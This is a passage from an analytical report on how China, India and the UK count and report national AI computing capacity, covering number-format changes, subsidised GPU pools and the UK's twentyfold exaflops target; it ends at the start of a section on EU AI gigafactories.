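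In one of the article's examples, China Telecom added 300 AI servers to its Wuhan centre and reported a gain of 2 EFLOPS, or 6.7 PFLOPS per server. A server with eight H100s reaches 7.9 PFLOPS in FP16 but only 0.5 PFLOPS in FP32. So by mid-2025, at least one large operator was reporting its computing capacity in FP16 or a shorter format.

### The second half of 2025

The official total doubled again between June and December 2025. Both figures are in FP16, so this time the number format can't explain the increase. The number of racks in use rose by 27 per cent, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. New AI servers do far more calculation per rack than older equipment, so a real doubling is possible. It would still have surprised the industry, because the official total was 53 per cent above the 1,037 EFLOPS that IDC (2025) had forecast for the year. IDC's previous edition had forecast that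 China would not reach 1,117 EFLOPS until 2027.

Some of the increase may again have come from existing sites being counted for the first time, as operators registered and local platforms connected. Growth since December 2025 has been steadier, and there is some physical evidence for it. The number of sites with more than 10,000 AI chips rose from 42 to 52 in the first half of 2026, according to official figures in CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026).

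### A change without an announcement

The public announcements do not say that the format changed. Xiong gave the 788 EFLOPS figure without naming a format or mentioning a break with earlier figures. An explanation may exist in survey instructions or a statistical manual, but the only sign of the change in the headline figures is the label, which is FP32 in the NDA's report for 2024 and FP16 in its report for 2025. Xinhua included the FP16 label when it summarised the report for 2025 in Chinese, but Global Times left it out in English.

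Official media then presented the change as growth. The People's Daily article *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), which the Henan provincial government posted on its English website, called the 788 EFLOPS a "significant increase" from the 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. That would be growth of 776 per cent in six months, whereas the 40 per cent forecast in the headline would have raised the official 90 EFLOPS to only 126 over the year. The headline figure matches IDC's forecast for IDC's own series.

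None of this is good evidence that the government meant to inflate its figures. FP16 is a better unit than FP32 for AI hardware, and CAICT and the NDA both state the format in their own publications. The ministry's claim of 177 per cent growth in the year to June 2026 also compares two figures from the new series. Still, a state that wanted others to rely on its figures would announce such a change and publish the figure for at least one date in both formats. Without that overlap, foreign analysts have to estimate the conversion factor.

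### Do the provincial figures fit?

Provinces and cities publish their own totals, which provide a rough check on the national total. China Daily reports the figure for Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres. The provincial government gives the figure for Jiangsu, an industrial coastal province, in *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). 廉 (2026) describes Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia.

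| Place | Date | All computing | Intelligent computing | Share of the national 1,590 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guizhou | 2025 | Over 150 EFLOPS | At least 135 EFLOPS | 8.5% |
| Hohhot | 2021–2025 plan period | Over 125 EFLOPS | About 120 EFLOPS | 7.5% |
| Jiangsu | End of 2025 | 88.3 EFLOPS | 65.5 EFLOPS | 4.1% |

The three places together account for about 320 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, a fifth of the national total at the end of 2025. That share is plausible, since Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are both national hubs. None of the three sources gives a number format, but the figures make sense only on the new basis. On the old basis, the three places' AI computing would exceed the whole country's computing of every kind a year earlier.

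Guizhou seems to have reported its compute in a shorter number format than FP32 before the national series changed. Its 2025 total was nearly three times its 2024 total, so the 2024 total must have been slightly more than 50 EFLOPS. That would be nearly a fifth of China's FP32 total, a large share for one of the country's poorer provinces.

The test is weak because it would reveal an overcount only if all 31 provincial-level regions published comparable data, though it would expose a national figure that was far too low. The provincial totals also probably mix number formats. Jiangsu adds 22.8 EFLOPS of other computing to its AI capacity, and if it measures ordinary servers in FP32, as CAICT does, the sum has no clear meaning. The date of Hohhot's figure is also unclear, because 廉 credits the capacity to the five-year period that ended in 2025 but wrote in June 2026.

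Local targets deserve more caution than local totals. Guizhou aims for 190 EFLOPS in 2026, an increase of about a quarter. Hohhot's target is more than 400 EFLOPS by the end of the year, over three times its reported capacity. Reaching 400 would add 275 EFLOPS, equal to 27 per cent of what the whole country added in the first nine months of 2026.

### From 300 to 9,800 EFLOPS

China's two national targets also appear to use different formats. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which five other government bodies co-signed, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing by 2025, with 35 per cent of it, or 105 EFLOPS, intelligent computing. The plan's glossary does not specify a number format for EFLOPS, but it equates one EFLOPS to about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. One Tianhe-2A has a peak of roughly 100 PFLOPS in FP64 and about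 twice that in FP32, so five of them make about 1 EFLOPS in FP32. The target therefore appears to use FP32, like the old series.

By the new measure, China had seven times its 2025 target for intelligent computing before the end of April that year. Yet in May 2025 China Daily still listed the 300 EFLOPS and the 35 per cent as goals for the year. Those goals used the old unit, and China almost certainly met them. If AI capacity in FP32 grew from March to December at the same rate as in the new series, it would have risen from 90 EFLOPS to at least 190. Adding the 190 EFLOPS of other computing that already existed would bring the total to about 380 EFLOPS.

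The next target is in the ministry's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), published in September 2026. Its table of indicators lists intelligent computing at 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025, with a target of 9,800 for 2030. The table gives no number format, but the 2025 figure matches the NDA's FP16 total, so the target is presumably also in FP16. The plan also calls for clusters of 100,000 or more chips and greater use of Chinese-made processors.

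An increase from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS in five years is a factor of 6.2, or 44 per cent a year. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* gives a factor of four because it starts from July 2026. Either way, the planned pace is far below the 177 per cent growth recorded in the year to June 2026. Some of that growth may reflect better counting in late 2025, so a safer guide is the three quarters to September 2026, when the annual rate was about 92 per cent. At that rate, China would reach 9,800 EFLOPS in autumn 2028, two years early. To reach it on time, China needs only 37 per cent growth a year from the September total.

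The target therefore looks more like a minimum that officials are confident of reaching than a forecast. Reported totals exceeded the 2023 plan's targets, reaching 230 EFLOPS in 2023 against a target of 220, and 280 in 2024 against a target of 260. The new plan's investment estimate is similarly conservative. Telecoms operators and larger internet companies are expected to spend 3.8 trillion yuan on information infrastructure over five years, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five.

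Officials may also expect growth to slow. Chinese companies can't buy the best foreign chips, and domestic factories may not keep up with demand. The government also has reasons to discourage overbuilding, because many local centres have struggled to find users. In April 2026 another vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, promised "orderly, demand-driven" development. A modest national target gives local governments less reason to build just to reach a figure, although Hohhot's plans suggest this doesn't always work.

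For other governments, the 9,800 EFLOPS figure is useful mainly as a sign of the minimum Beijing expects to have. Nothing in the plan limits China to that amount.

The lack of a stated number format could matter again before 2030. In the People's Daily article, an executive at the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads said that AI developers had moved from FP32 to FP16 and could double their computing efficiency with FP8. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had adapted a model to an FP8 variant meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. If the official series also switched to FP8, China could report 9,800 EFLOPS with hardware that would count as only 4,900 in today's unit. Hardware capacity would then need to grow by 25 per cent a year instead of 44.

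## India's count of subsidised GPUs

India's published figure covers much less hardware than China's but is far easier to trace. Private companies offer their onboarded GPUs on a portal that is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The best-known total is still 38,231 GPUs, from March 2026, but a later official table adds up to 45,081.

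### How a chip enters the count

In August 2024 IndiaAI, the unit that runs the mission, invited cloud and data-centre companies to apply for empanelment, Indian officials' term for being placed on an approved list. Nineteen companies applied, and 13 of them passed a first check and made presentations, according to NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division. Officials opened price bids from ten companies, as the minister told parliament in MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025).

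Each company quoted hourly prices for the types of chip it could supply. The other bidders then had to match the lowest quote for each type, known as L1. They had about two weeks to do so and matched it for roughly 14,000 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *10 Firms Set to Provide 14K GPUs*. Later rounds are planned for every quarter, and companies can join them by bidding at or below the existing L1 price.

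Approved users rent the chips through the portal, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill. The L1 prices averaged 115 rupees per GPU-hour in March 2025, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). With the full subsidy, the user pays 69 rupees, which is close to the 65 that officials usually quote, so the 65 is probably an average after subsidy. Better chips cost more. The second tender's L1 prices, as reproduced by veda.ng, are 153 rupees for an H100 and 323 for Nvidia's newer B200, or about 92 and 194 after a 40 per cent subsidy.

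The government could not have bought this much hardware. IndiaAI's chief executive put the cost of 1,000 GPUs at 5 to 8 billion rupees, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100,000*. The mission's five-year allocation for compute is 45.6 billion rupees, enough for 5,700 to 9,100 GPUs at those prices. Renting lets the ministry list many more, but they belong to the companies or their suppliers. Empanelment lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12, so GPUs could drop out of the count in 2028 even if they remain in place.

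### From 10,000 to 45,081

| Date | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 or more | Planned |
| February 2025 | 18,693 | Offered by ten qualified bidders |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | Offered at L1 prices |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Empanelled or offered after two rounds |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Onboarded |
| Undated, probably mid-2026 | 45,081 | Empanelled |

The May 2025 total combined 18,417 chips from the first round with 15,916 from the second, according to NeGD. The first-round number had therefore changed twice in four months.

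The table of 45,081 chips on IndiaAI's portal is undated, but it probably existed by 29 June 2026, when a headline in Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) mentioned "45K GPUs". The table lists 14 providers, whereas the minister told parliament in July that there were 15, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its total is the highest official count that names the chips, although other government pages continued to give "more than 38 thousand".

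On 17 February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 20,000 more GPUs would arrive "in the coming weeks", which would bring the total above 58,000 (*India's AI Moment*, 2026, from PIB, the government's press office). Five weeks later, parliament was told the total was 38,231. A commentary in Rising Kashmir nevertheless said the national pool already had more than 58,000.

The 62,000 figure comes from *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, an undated trade article which says the ministry has "reportedly" added 24,000 GPUs. No official figure supports that total. The 24,000 GPUs may have been planned rather than delivered, because Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) said in February that the ministry was looking to add 25,000, mostly B200s. The 200,000 goal comes from the same trade article and also lacks official confirmation.

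IndiaAI's chief executive has spoken of passing 100,000 GPUs, and Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date. India will almost certainly miss that date, because the tender under way in October was for 10,000 chips, which would bring the total to about 55,000.

### Unlike chips in one total

The three completed rounds brought in different mixes of hardware. Business Standard lists the main types in the first round, and Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reports the B200s in the second. The third-round figures come from *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, a summary of press reports by ICAI, an accountants' institute.

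| Chip | First round | Second round | Third round | Portal table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 12,896 | Not itemised | 1,300 | 16,496 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,480 | Not itemised | 800 | 7,916 |
| Nvidia B200 | Not itemised | 8,192 | None | 8,192 |
| Nvidia L4 | Not itemised | Not itemised | 700 | 1,608 |
| Google Trillium | None | None | 1,050 | 5,548 |
| Other or not itemised | 4,317 | 7,724 | None | 5,321 |
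| Total | 18,693 | 15,916 | About 3,850 | 45,081 |

Trillium is a tensor processing unit (TPU), a type of AI chip made by Google, not a GPU. The 38,231 "GPUs" reported to parliament almost certainly include the 1,050 TPUs, because adding the third round's 2,800 GPUs to 34,333 gives 37,133, and the total passes 38,000 only if the TPUs are included. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) announced more than 38,000 GPUs and, "in addition", 1,050 TPUs, so it appears to have counted the TPUs twice.

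Counting TPUs as GPUs barely distorts an estimate of capacity, because a Trillium chip is nearly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Counting small chips the same as large ones distorts it much more. In FP16 without sparsity, a B200 reaches about 2,250 TFLOPS and an L4 about 121, so the pool's 1,608 L4s have about the same combined throughput as 86 B200s. If the ministry reported 1,000 more chips, the added capacity could be almost twenty times greater with B200s than with L4s. Converting the pool to H100-equivalents would remove most of this distortion.

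If the 38,231 chips included 1,050 TPUs, about two-thirds of the 6,850 chips added since March 2026 are TPUs. The portal table now lists 38,085 Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so the claim of "more than 38,000 GPUs" has become literally true.

Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research organisation at the Indian Institute of Science, complained that many of the GPUs are better suited to running finished models than to training frontier ones (Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*). The pool looks better than that on paper, since H100s, H200s and B200s make up 72 per cent of the chips in the table. But a large training run also needs thousands of chips on one fast network, and the table doesn't show how the chips are networked. Only Yotta Data Services, with 17,408 chips, lists more than 6,000, and half of the 14 providers list between 1,000 and 1,080.

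Some entries may also overlap. Four providers each list exactly 100 of Amazon's Trainium chips and 200 of its Inferentia chips. Amazon generally keeps these chips in its own data centres, so the four are probably reselling its cloud service. The table doesn't show whether they have reserved 1,200 separate chips or are all offering access to the same ones.

### Contracted and installed

About half the chips in the count existed as working machines in mid-2025. Providers had installed some 17,300 of the 34,333 by a review meeting on 16 June, according to press reports that Indian Infrastructure and Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* summarise. Progress varied widely:

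- Yotta had installed nearly half its chips.
- NxtGen had installed 51 per cent.
- Cyfuture had installed 4 per cent.
- Jio Platforms and CtrlS had installed none.

None of this broke the rules, because first-round companies had six months from their letters of intent, until 7 August 2025, to install their chips, and the second round had only just finished. The ministry counts commitments, so whenever the programme is growing, its total will include chips that won't be installed for months.

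Cyfuture had submitted the lowest bid in every category it entered in the second round, so a company with almost none of its promised hardware in place had set the prices that better-equipped rivals had to match.

The June figure is hard to reconcile with the minister's statement to parliament in February 2025 that 14,461 of the 18,693 chips on offer were already installed and "available for immediate use". The June figure is only about 2,800 higher, yet Yotta alone received 4,296 H100s in early May, for the model developer Sarvam and the government's translation service. Bidders may have counted chips still on order in February as installed, or some of the installed chips may never have entered the final pool.

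Later official texts blur the distinction. One PIB document from around the February 2026 summit describes all 38,000 GPUs as "deployed" but gives no count of installed GPUs.

### Allocated, used and paid for

IndiaAI has more detailed data than it usually publishes. A letter it sent to providers, which The Economic Times reported and veda.ng repeats, lists 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 in use, or 22 per cent of those committed. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), a March digest, similarly put use at a fifth and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

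The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, reported 15,114 GPUs in use and just over 300 users in February. Those GPUs are about 38 per cent of the roughly 40,000 it counted in the pool. The share of assigned chips in the letter is the same, so Takshashila probably counted assigned GPUs as "in use".

The official total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, which did not change between July and August 2026, is incomplete. Sarvam's allocation alone, 4,096 H100s for six months, comes to about 17.9 million hours, nearly twice the official total. Sarvam's reported bill of 2.47 billion rupees supports this calculation, because it implies about 138 rupees an hour, roughly the going rate for an H100. The official total must therefore exclude at least part of the hours granted to developers of large models, so dividing it by the size of the pool understates usage.

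The beneficiaries also differ somewhat from those that official descriptions emphasise. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government entities, 76 to start-ups and small firms, and 36 to academics, researchers and students, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

Spending has been low. The mission spent 192 million rupees in the financial year 2024–25, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government then cut the 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion and set 10 billion for 2026–27. Outlook Business' undated article *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that about 1.12 billion rupees in GPU subsidies had been paid. Sarvam's reported subsidy of 987 million would be 88 per cent of that.

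These budgets could not cover the subsidy if the pool were fully used. Running 38,231 chips for a year at 115 rupees an hour each would cost 38.5 billion rupees, and a 40 per cent subsidy would be 15.4 billion. That is one and a half times the whole mission's budget for 2026–27, which must also pay for datasets, training and start-up funding.

Uptake in India is low even though other Indian companies can't get enough chips. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) found firms waiting three to four months for deliveries, and the payments company Juspay said it was short of GPUs. Eligibility rules explain part of the mismatch. The portal is for recognised start-ups with AI experience, small firms, public bodies and researchers with a sufficient citation record. A committee reviews requests for more than 5,000 GPU-hours, which eight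 chips would use up in 26 days. One consultant told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases put longer jobs at risk. Some buyers also want their own hardware, which a cloud portal doesn't supply. The robotics company CynLr, for example, was waiting for cards.

The government has responded by changing the terms. In the latest round it plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 GPUs in advance and pass it on to users. Those chips would be a firmer commitment than the earlier ones because the state would pay for them whether or not anyone applied. At 115 rupees per GPU-hour, however, the purchase would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's entire compute allocation. Officials also plan to let providers sell capacity at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world, so foreign companies could be using some of the chips in India's count.

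### "National compute capacity"

The government has described this pool as the country's whole capacity. Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) accurately calls the shared facility "common" in its headline, but its first sentence inaccurately states that "India's national compute capacity has crossed 34000 GPUs".

The count leaves out other AI hardware in India. In February 2025 the ministry told parliament that companies that had failed to qualify for the tender had more GPUs. The count also excludes chips that firms such as Juspay buy for themselves and any commercial cloud capacity that providers haven't offered to the scheme. If the GPUs in the pool drew power at the rate of an H100 server, the pool would use about 50 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the 1,280 megawatts of cloud data-centre capacity that PIB reports for India. Most of the rest powers ordinary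 servers, but nobody has published how much of it serves AI.

State-owned machines are also separate from the subsidised GPU count. The government's AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi-AI systems together have 656 A100s, and in August 2026 a minister reported an order for a new AI system of about 1.1 EFLOPS in Delhi (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). At FP16 without sparsity, that is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s. The National Supercomputing Mission had 40 machines totalling 68 petaflops in September, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).

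The speeds the ministry reports for different systems are not comparable. In a parliamentary answer, it credits AIRAWAT with 200 "AI petaflops" from 320 A100s, or 625 TFLOPS per chip, which matches the A100's FP16 speed with sparsity. The same answer lists another system with twice as many GPUs but only 20 petaflops, presumably measured in FP64.

Calling this capacity "national" can also overstate India's control over it. Two providers, Ishan Infotech and Sify, list Google Cloud as the cloud service for their bids. Together they account for 9,056 chips, a fifth of the chips in the portal table. These chips may well be in India, but Google, an American company, runs the cloud service.

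A text from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau described the first round's 18,693 chips as a facility with nearly nine times the capacity of DeepSeek. The comparison was apparently between chips that ten companies had offered, some of them not yet installed, and the roughly 2,000 chips on which DeepSeek trained one model.

### What outsiders can check

India's record is still unusually open. The portal table breaks the pool down by 14 named providers and 13 types of chip, and its rows and columns add up. Anyone can ask a listed company about its entry or compare it with the company's accounts. The government also published the L1 prices and the names of the companies that bid them. A March 2026 press report names Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar as the cities that house the hardware (Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses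 and Compute Capacity*).

Parliament adds a further check, because ministers answer in writing on a known date and members can ask again. The public learned from such answers how little money IndiaAI had received. The ministry's February 2025 answer also separated installed chips from those only on offer. Repeating that split with each new total would show how much of India's count is working hardware. IndiaAI already collects installation reports from its providers.

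## The UK's AI exaflops and its twentyfold target

The UK government plans to expand its public AI supercomputers from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. Like India's count, the figure covers a public pool, but the UK's pool contains only a few machines, and the largest is well documented. Outsiders can therefore work out what an AI exaflop is, even though the government's plans don't define it.

### Public machines for researchers and start-ups

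The pool, called the AI Research Resource (AIRR), opened fully in July 2025 with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* (2025). Isambard-AI is much larger, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an H100 GPU with a CPU. Dawn has about 1,000 Intel GPUs.

UK researchers, public bodies and small firms can use AIRR for free. The government also guarantees time to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and to Sovereign AI, a state-backed fund for British AI companies. Universities have been the heaviest users. Consultants at London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities in their evaluation for the government, which Salmon (2026) summarises in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. The machines met demand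 during the period the consultants studied, but they saw early signs of a shortage as Sovereign AI began to hand out time.

AIRR leaves out company hardware by design. The twentyfold goal comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The plan divides the UK's compute into capacity the public sector owns or allocates, private capacity in the country, and capacity abroad that the UK can use through partnerships. The goal applies only to the public part, which, according to the plan, is likely to be the smallest.

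Salmon also reports an estimate by another consultancy, Technopolis, that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of the UK's demand for advanced compute. This is very unlikely to be a share of computing time, because Technopolis puts demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and Isambard-AI running continuously could supply 48 million, or about 0.1 per cent. The figure may reflect the share of survey respondents who used national machines, and Technopolis warned that such users were probably over-represented.

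### Deriving the AI exaflop

The team that runs Isambard-AI stated the number format behind the machine's speed figure before the government adopted that figure. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives the speed as over 21 exaflops in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, or about 4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per GPU. Dividing 21 exaflops by the machine's 5,448 GPUs gives 3.85 petaflops each.

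Nvidia's datasheet for the GH200 lists 3.958 petaFLOPS in FP8 with sparsity and 1.979 without. For 5,448 chips, that comes to 21.6 exaflops with sparsity or 10.8 without, and only the first figure fits "over 21". An AI exaflop is therefore 10^18 FP8 operations per second at peak, including the doubling for sparsity. China's total probably uses FP16 without sparsity, and an exaflop on that basis takes four times as many of these chips.

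The same machine has very different speeds on other measures. The first three rows below follow from the datasheet, and the last two come from The Next Web's *Britain just launched its top supercomputer* (2025).

| Measure | Isambard-AI's speed |
|---|---|
| FP8 with sparsity | 21.6 exaflops |
| FP8 without sparsity | 10.8 exaflops |
| FP16 without sparsity | 5.4 exaflops |
| FP64, theoretical peak | 0.279 exaflops |
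| FP64, measured in a standard benchmark | 0.217 exaflops |

The University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI, gives a figure about a hundredth of the government's. Its article *Bristol is home to the world’s fastest university-based supercomputer* lists "over 200 petaflops of AI performance", which is probably the 64-bit benchmark result with the word "AI" added.

The government's explanation of the unit doesn't help much. In a box headed "AI ExaFLOPs Explained", DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) equates one second of AIRR's work with a billion people each doing one calculation a second on a calculator for 665 years. The arithmetic is right, but an ordinary calculator shows eight or more digits, while an FP8 number holds about one. The same people would need about nine years to match one second of Isambard-AI's work at its FP64 peak.

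The roadmap gives 21 exaflops as AIRR's total, but Isambard-AI alone accounts for all of it. Intel's ratings imply that Dawn adds 0.8 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.7 in 8-bit integers, so the total should have been 22 or 23. The government seems to have used Isambard-AI's figure for both machines, which makes the stated capacity slightly too low.

### A fixed baseline without a number format

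The Action Plan of January 2025 called for an expansion of "at least 20x by 2030" but gave no starting figure. The roadmap, published six months later, set the baseline at 21 AI exaflops in 2025 and the target at 420 in 2030. It doesn't give the number format or mention sparsity.

The choice of baseline made the target much harder to meet. The UK government's infographic *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) gives capacity in 2024 as only 2 exaflops. Twenty times that would have been 40 exaflops, half of which Isambard-AI alone would have delivered.

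Ministers have since been less careful with the baseline. Isambard-AI is the baseline for the twentyfold target, so its launch contributed nothing to the 399 exaflops that the government still had to add. DSIT's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), nevertheless cites the launch as evidence that the department is "already making good on" the commitment.

The wording has also become less precise. The infographic drops "AI" from the unit and calls the figure "UK AI compute capacity". In the progress report's foreword, the prime minister writes of £2 billion to expand "UK compute capacity twentyfold". That sum includes up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that is not part of AIRR. The target leaves out nearly all the private hardware in the country, so a foreign reader who took these phrases literally would greatly underestimate how much compute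 the UK has.

### How newer chips could shrink the target

Newer chips also work in 4-bit formats, which can double the advertised speed again. Nvidia rates its GB200 system, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, at 720 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 1,440 in its 4-bit format, both with sparsity. That is 10 and 20 petaFLOPS per GPU.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed per chip | Chips needed for 420 exaflops |
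|---|---|---|
| GH200, FP8 without sparsity | 1.98 petaFLOPS | 212,000 |
| GH200, FP8 with sparsity | 3.96 petaFLOPS | 106,000 |
| Blackwell, FP8 with sparsity | 10 petaFLOPS | 42,000 |
| Blackwell, 4-bit with sparsity | 20 petaFLOPS | 21,000 |

The fall from 106,000 chips to 42,000 is real progress, because a Blackwell GPU does more work than a GH200 in the same number format. The further fall to 21,000 comes only from counting operations in a smaller format. The government could therefore meet its target with half as many chips and still use the unit as the roadmap defines it.

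A 4-bit count would reflect the extra speed available to users who run finished models in 4-bit formats, as developers increasingly do, but most training still needs numbers with more bits. Under the roadmap, AIRR is expected to handle both training and running models, so a single exaflop figure will describe it less well as the hardware becomes more varied.

The government has a financial reason to accept shorter number formats. The Action Plan assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs would buy eight times as many operations, so a twentyfold expansion would cost far less than twenty times as much. DSIT did not specify whether the eightfold gain includes a change in format.

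Even a full twentyfold increase would be modest under the Action Plan's own assumption that the compute needed for AI would keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the need would grow twentyfold in a little over two years.

### What the government has built since

By late 2026 AIRR had added one new machine. In January the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million to raise AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring, using AMD's MI355X chips. The resulting supercomputer, Zenith, officially launched in June. The trade publication Capacity reports that Zenith's two systems ranked 67th and 68th in that month's TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by the 64-bit benchmark.

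Nobody disclosed Zenith's precise specifications at the launch, according to BeBeez (2026). If "sixfold" means six times Dawn's 0.8 to 1.7 exaflops, Cambridge now has 5 to 10. Together with Isambard-AI, this gives AIRR about 27 to 32 AI exaflops, or 6 to 8 per cent of the target. The true figure could be lower, because the announcement also covered a machine for a separate national programme, with no breakdown of capacity between the two.

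The next large addition is a £750 million "heterogeneous" supercomputer, announced by the prime minister in June 2026, which will combine established chips with newer designs built for inference. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) splits the budget into £150 million for novel inference chips, £250 million for more specialised hardware, and £350 million for established chips and the data centre. The first phase should start in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029–30. In July 2026 DSIT was still asking universities and other research organisations whether they could host it.

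The UK government had planned to move faster. In its January 2025 response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it promised a new facility that would double AIRR's capacity and said it would settle the site and suppliers that year. Zenith is too small to be the promised facility.

Two other public machines, the Edinburgh supercomputer and Sunrise, are separate from AIRR but easily confused with it. The Edinburgh supercomputer has the same budget as the heterogeneous one but mainly serves modelling and simulation. The roadmap gave an expected date of early 2027, but EPCC (2026), which will run the machine, now expects service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. Sunrise, a smaller machine for fusion research at Culham in Oxfordshire, was due by June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer*.

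| Project | Part of AIRR? | Latest known status | Stated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Yes | Operating | 21 AI exaflops |
| Dawn | Yes | Operating | Not given separately |
| Zenith | At least in part | Launched June 2026 | "Sixfold" increase at Cambridge |
| AIRR cloud service | Yes | Up to £250 million earmarked; not yet open in July 2026 | None |
| Heterogeneous supercomputer | Yes | Seeking a host in July 2026 | None |
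| Edinburgh supercomputer | No | Choosing a supplier in autumn 2026 | None |
| Sunrise | No | Due by June 2026 | 6.74 exaflops |

The heterogeneous machine will probably have to supply most of the roughly 390 exaflops still missing. Sunrise, which costs £45 million and draws 1.4 megawatts, gives a rough idea of how hard that will be. If its 6.74 exaflops are in the same unit as AIRR's, 390 exaflops would cost £2.6 billion and draw 81 megawatts at the same rates. The new machine has a budget of £750 million and 20 to 30 megawatts, so its chips would need to deliver about three and a half times as many operations per pound as Sunrise's and roughly three to four times as many per watt.

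Those gains are within the Action Plan's assumptions for 2030, which were eight times the operations per pound and a fourfold cut in power. Counting operations at 4-bit precision could also account for up to half of the improvement on paper. The schedule looks like the bigger risk, because the financial year 2029–30 ends in March 2030 and a delay like Edinburgh's would push the full service into 2031. But Isambard-AI went from first proposal to launch in two years, which London Economics called "remarkable".

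The roadmap allows AIRR to grow partly through rented cloud services, which could fill some of the gap but would make the total harder to interpret. A supercomputer has a fixed peak speed, whereas a cloud contract might provide 1,000 chips for a month or for five years. The government hasn't explained how it would convert such a contract into AI exaflops.

### Private data centres and AI Growth Zones

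The government's largest AI infrastructure announcements are for private data centres, which don't count towards the 420 exaflops. Many of the announcements involve AI Growth Zones, areas where developers get faster planning approval and help with power connections. The roadmap calls for a core group of sites that can each supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030. A 500-megawatt site would draw 100 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

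The roadmap also forecasts that the UK will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the country's current data-centre capacity. This is an estimate of demand, not a commitment to build, and the roadmap gives no exaflops figure for it.

By January 2026 the government had designated five zones, in Oxfordshire, north and south Wales, north-east England and Lanarkshire. The progress report credits them with "generating £28.2 billion in investment", while the infographic gives £68 billion "pledged" since January 2025, apparently for a wider set of projects. "Pledged" is more accurate, because companies can still change their plans. The progress report also lists "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the remaining work.

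The government's own scorecard doesn't measure construction either. It considered 38 of the Action Plan's 50 actions complete after a year, but these range from skills courses to data policy. The press was more sceptical. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) accepted that money had arrived but questioned whether the infrastructure was keeping up. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, lowered expectations herself when she said that the UK "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, a remark quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

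Ministers presented the publicly funded Sunrise as a key first step at Culham, the first zone the government named. Sunrise's 1.4 megawatts are about 0.3 per cent of the roadmap's 500-megawatt target for each major site.

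## The EU's planned AI gigafactories

The EU has two programmes with similar names. Its AI Factories are public supercomputers with support services, and several are already running. Its AI gigafactories would be several times larger, and companies would build them mostly with private money. No gigafactory exists yet, and in late 2026 the EU was still collecting bids.

### The AI Factories

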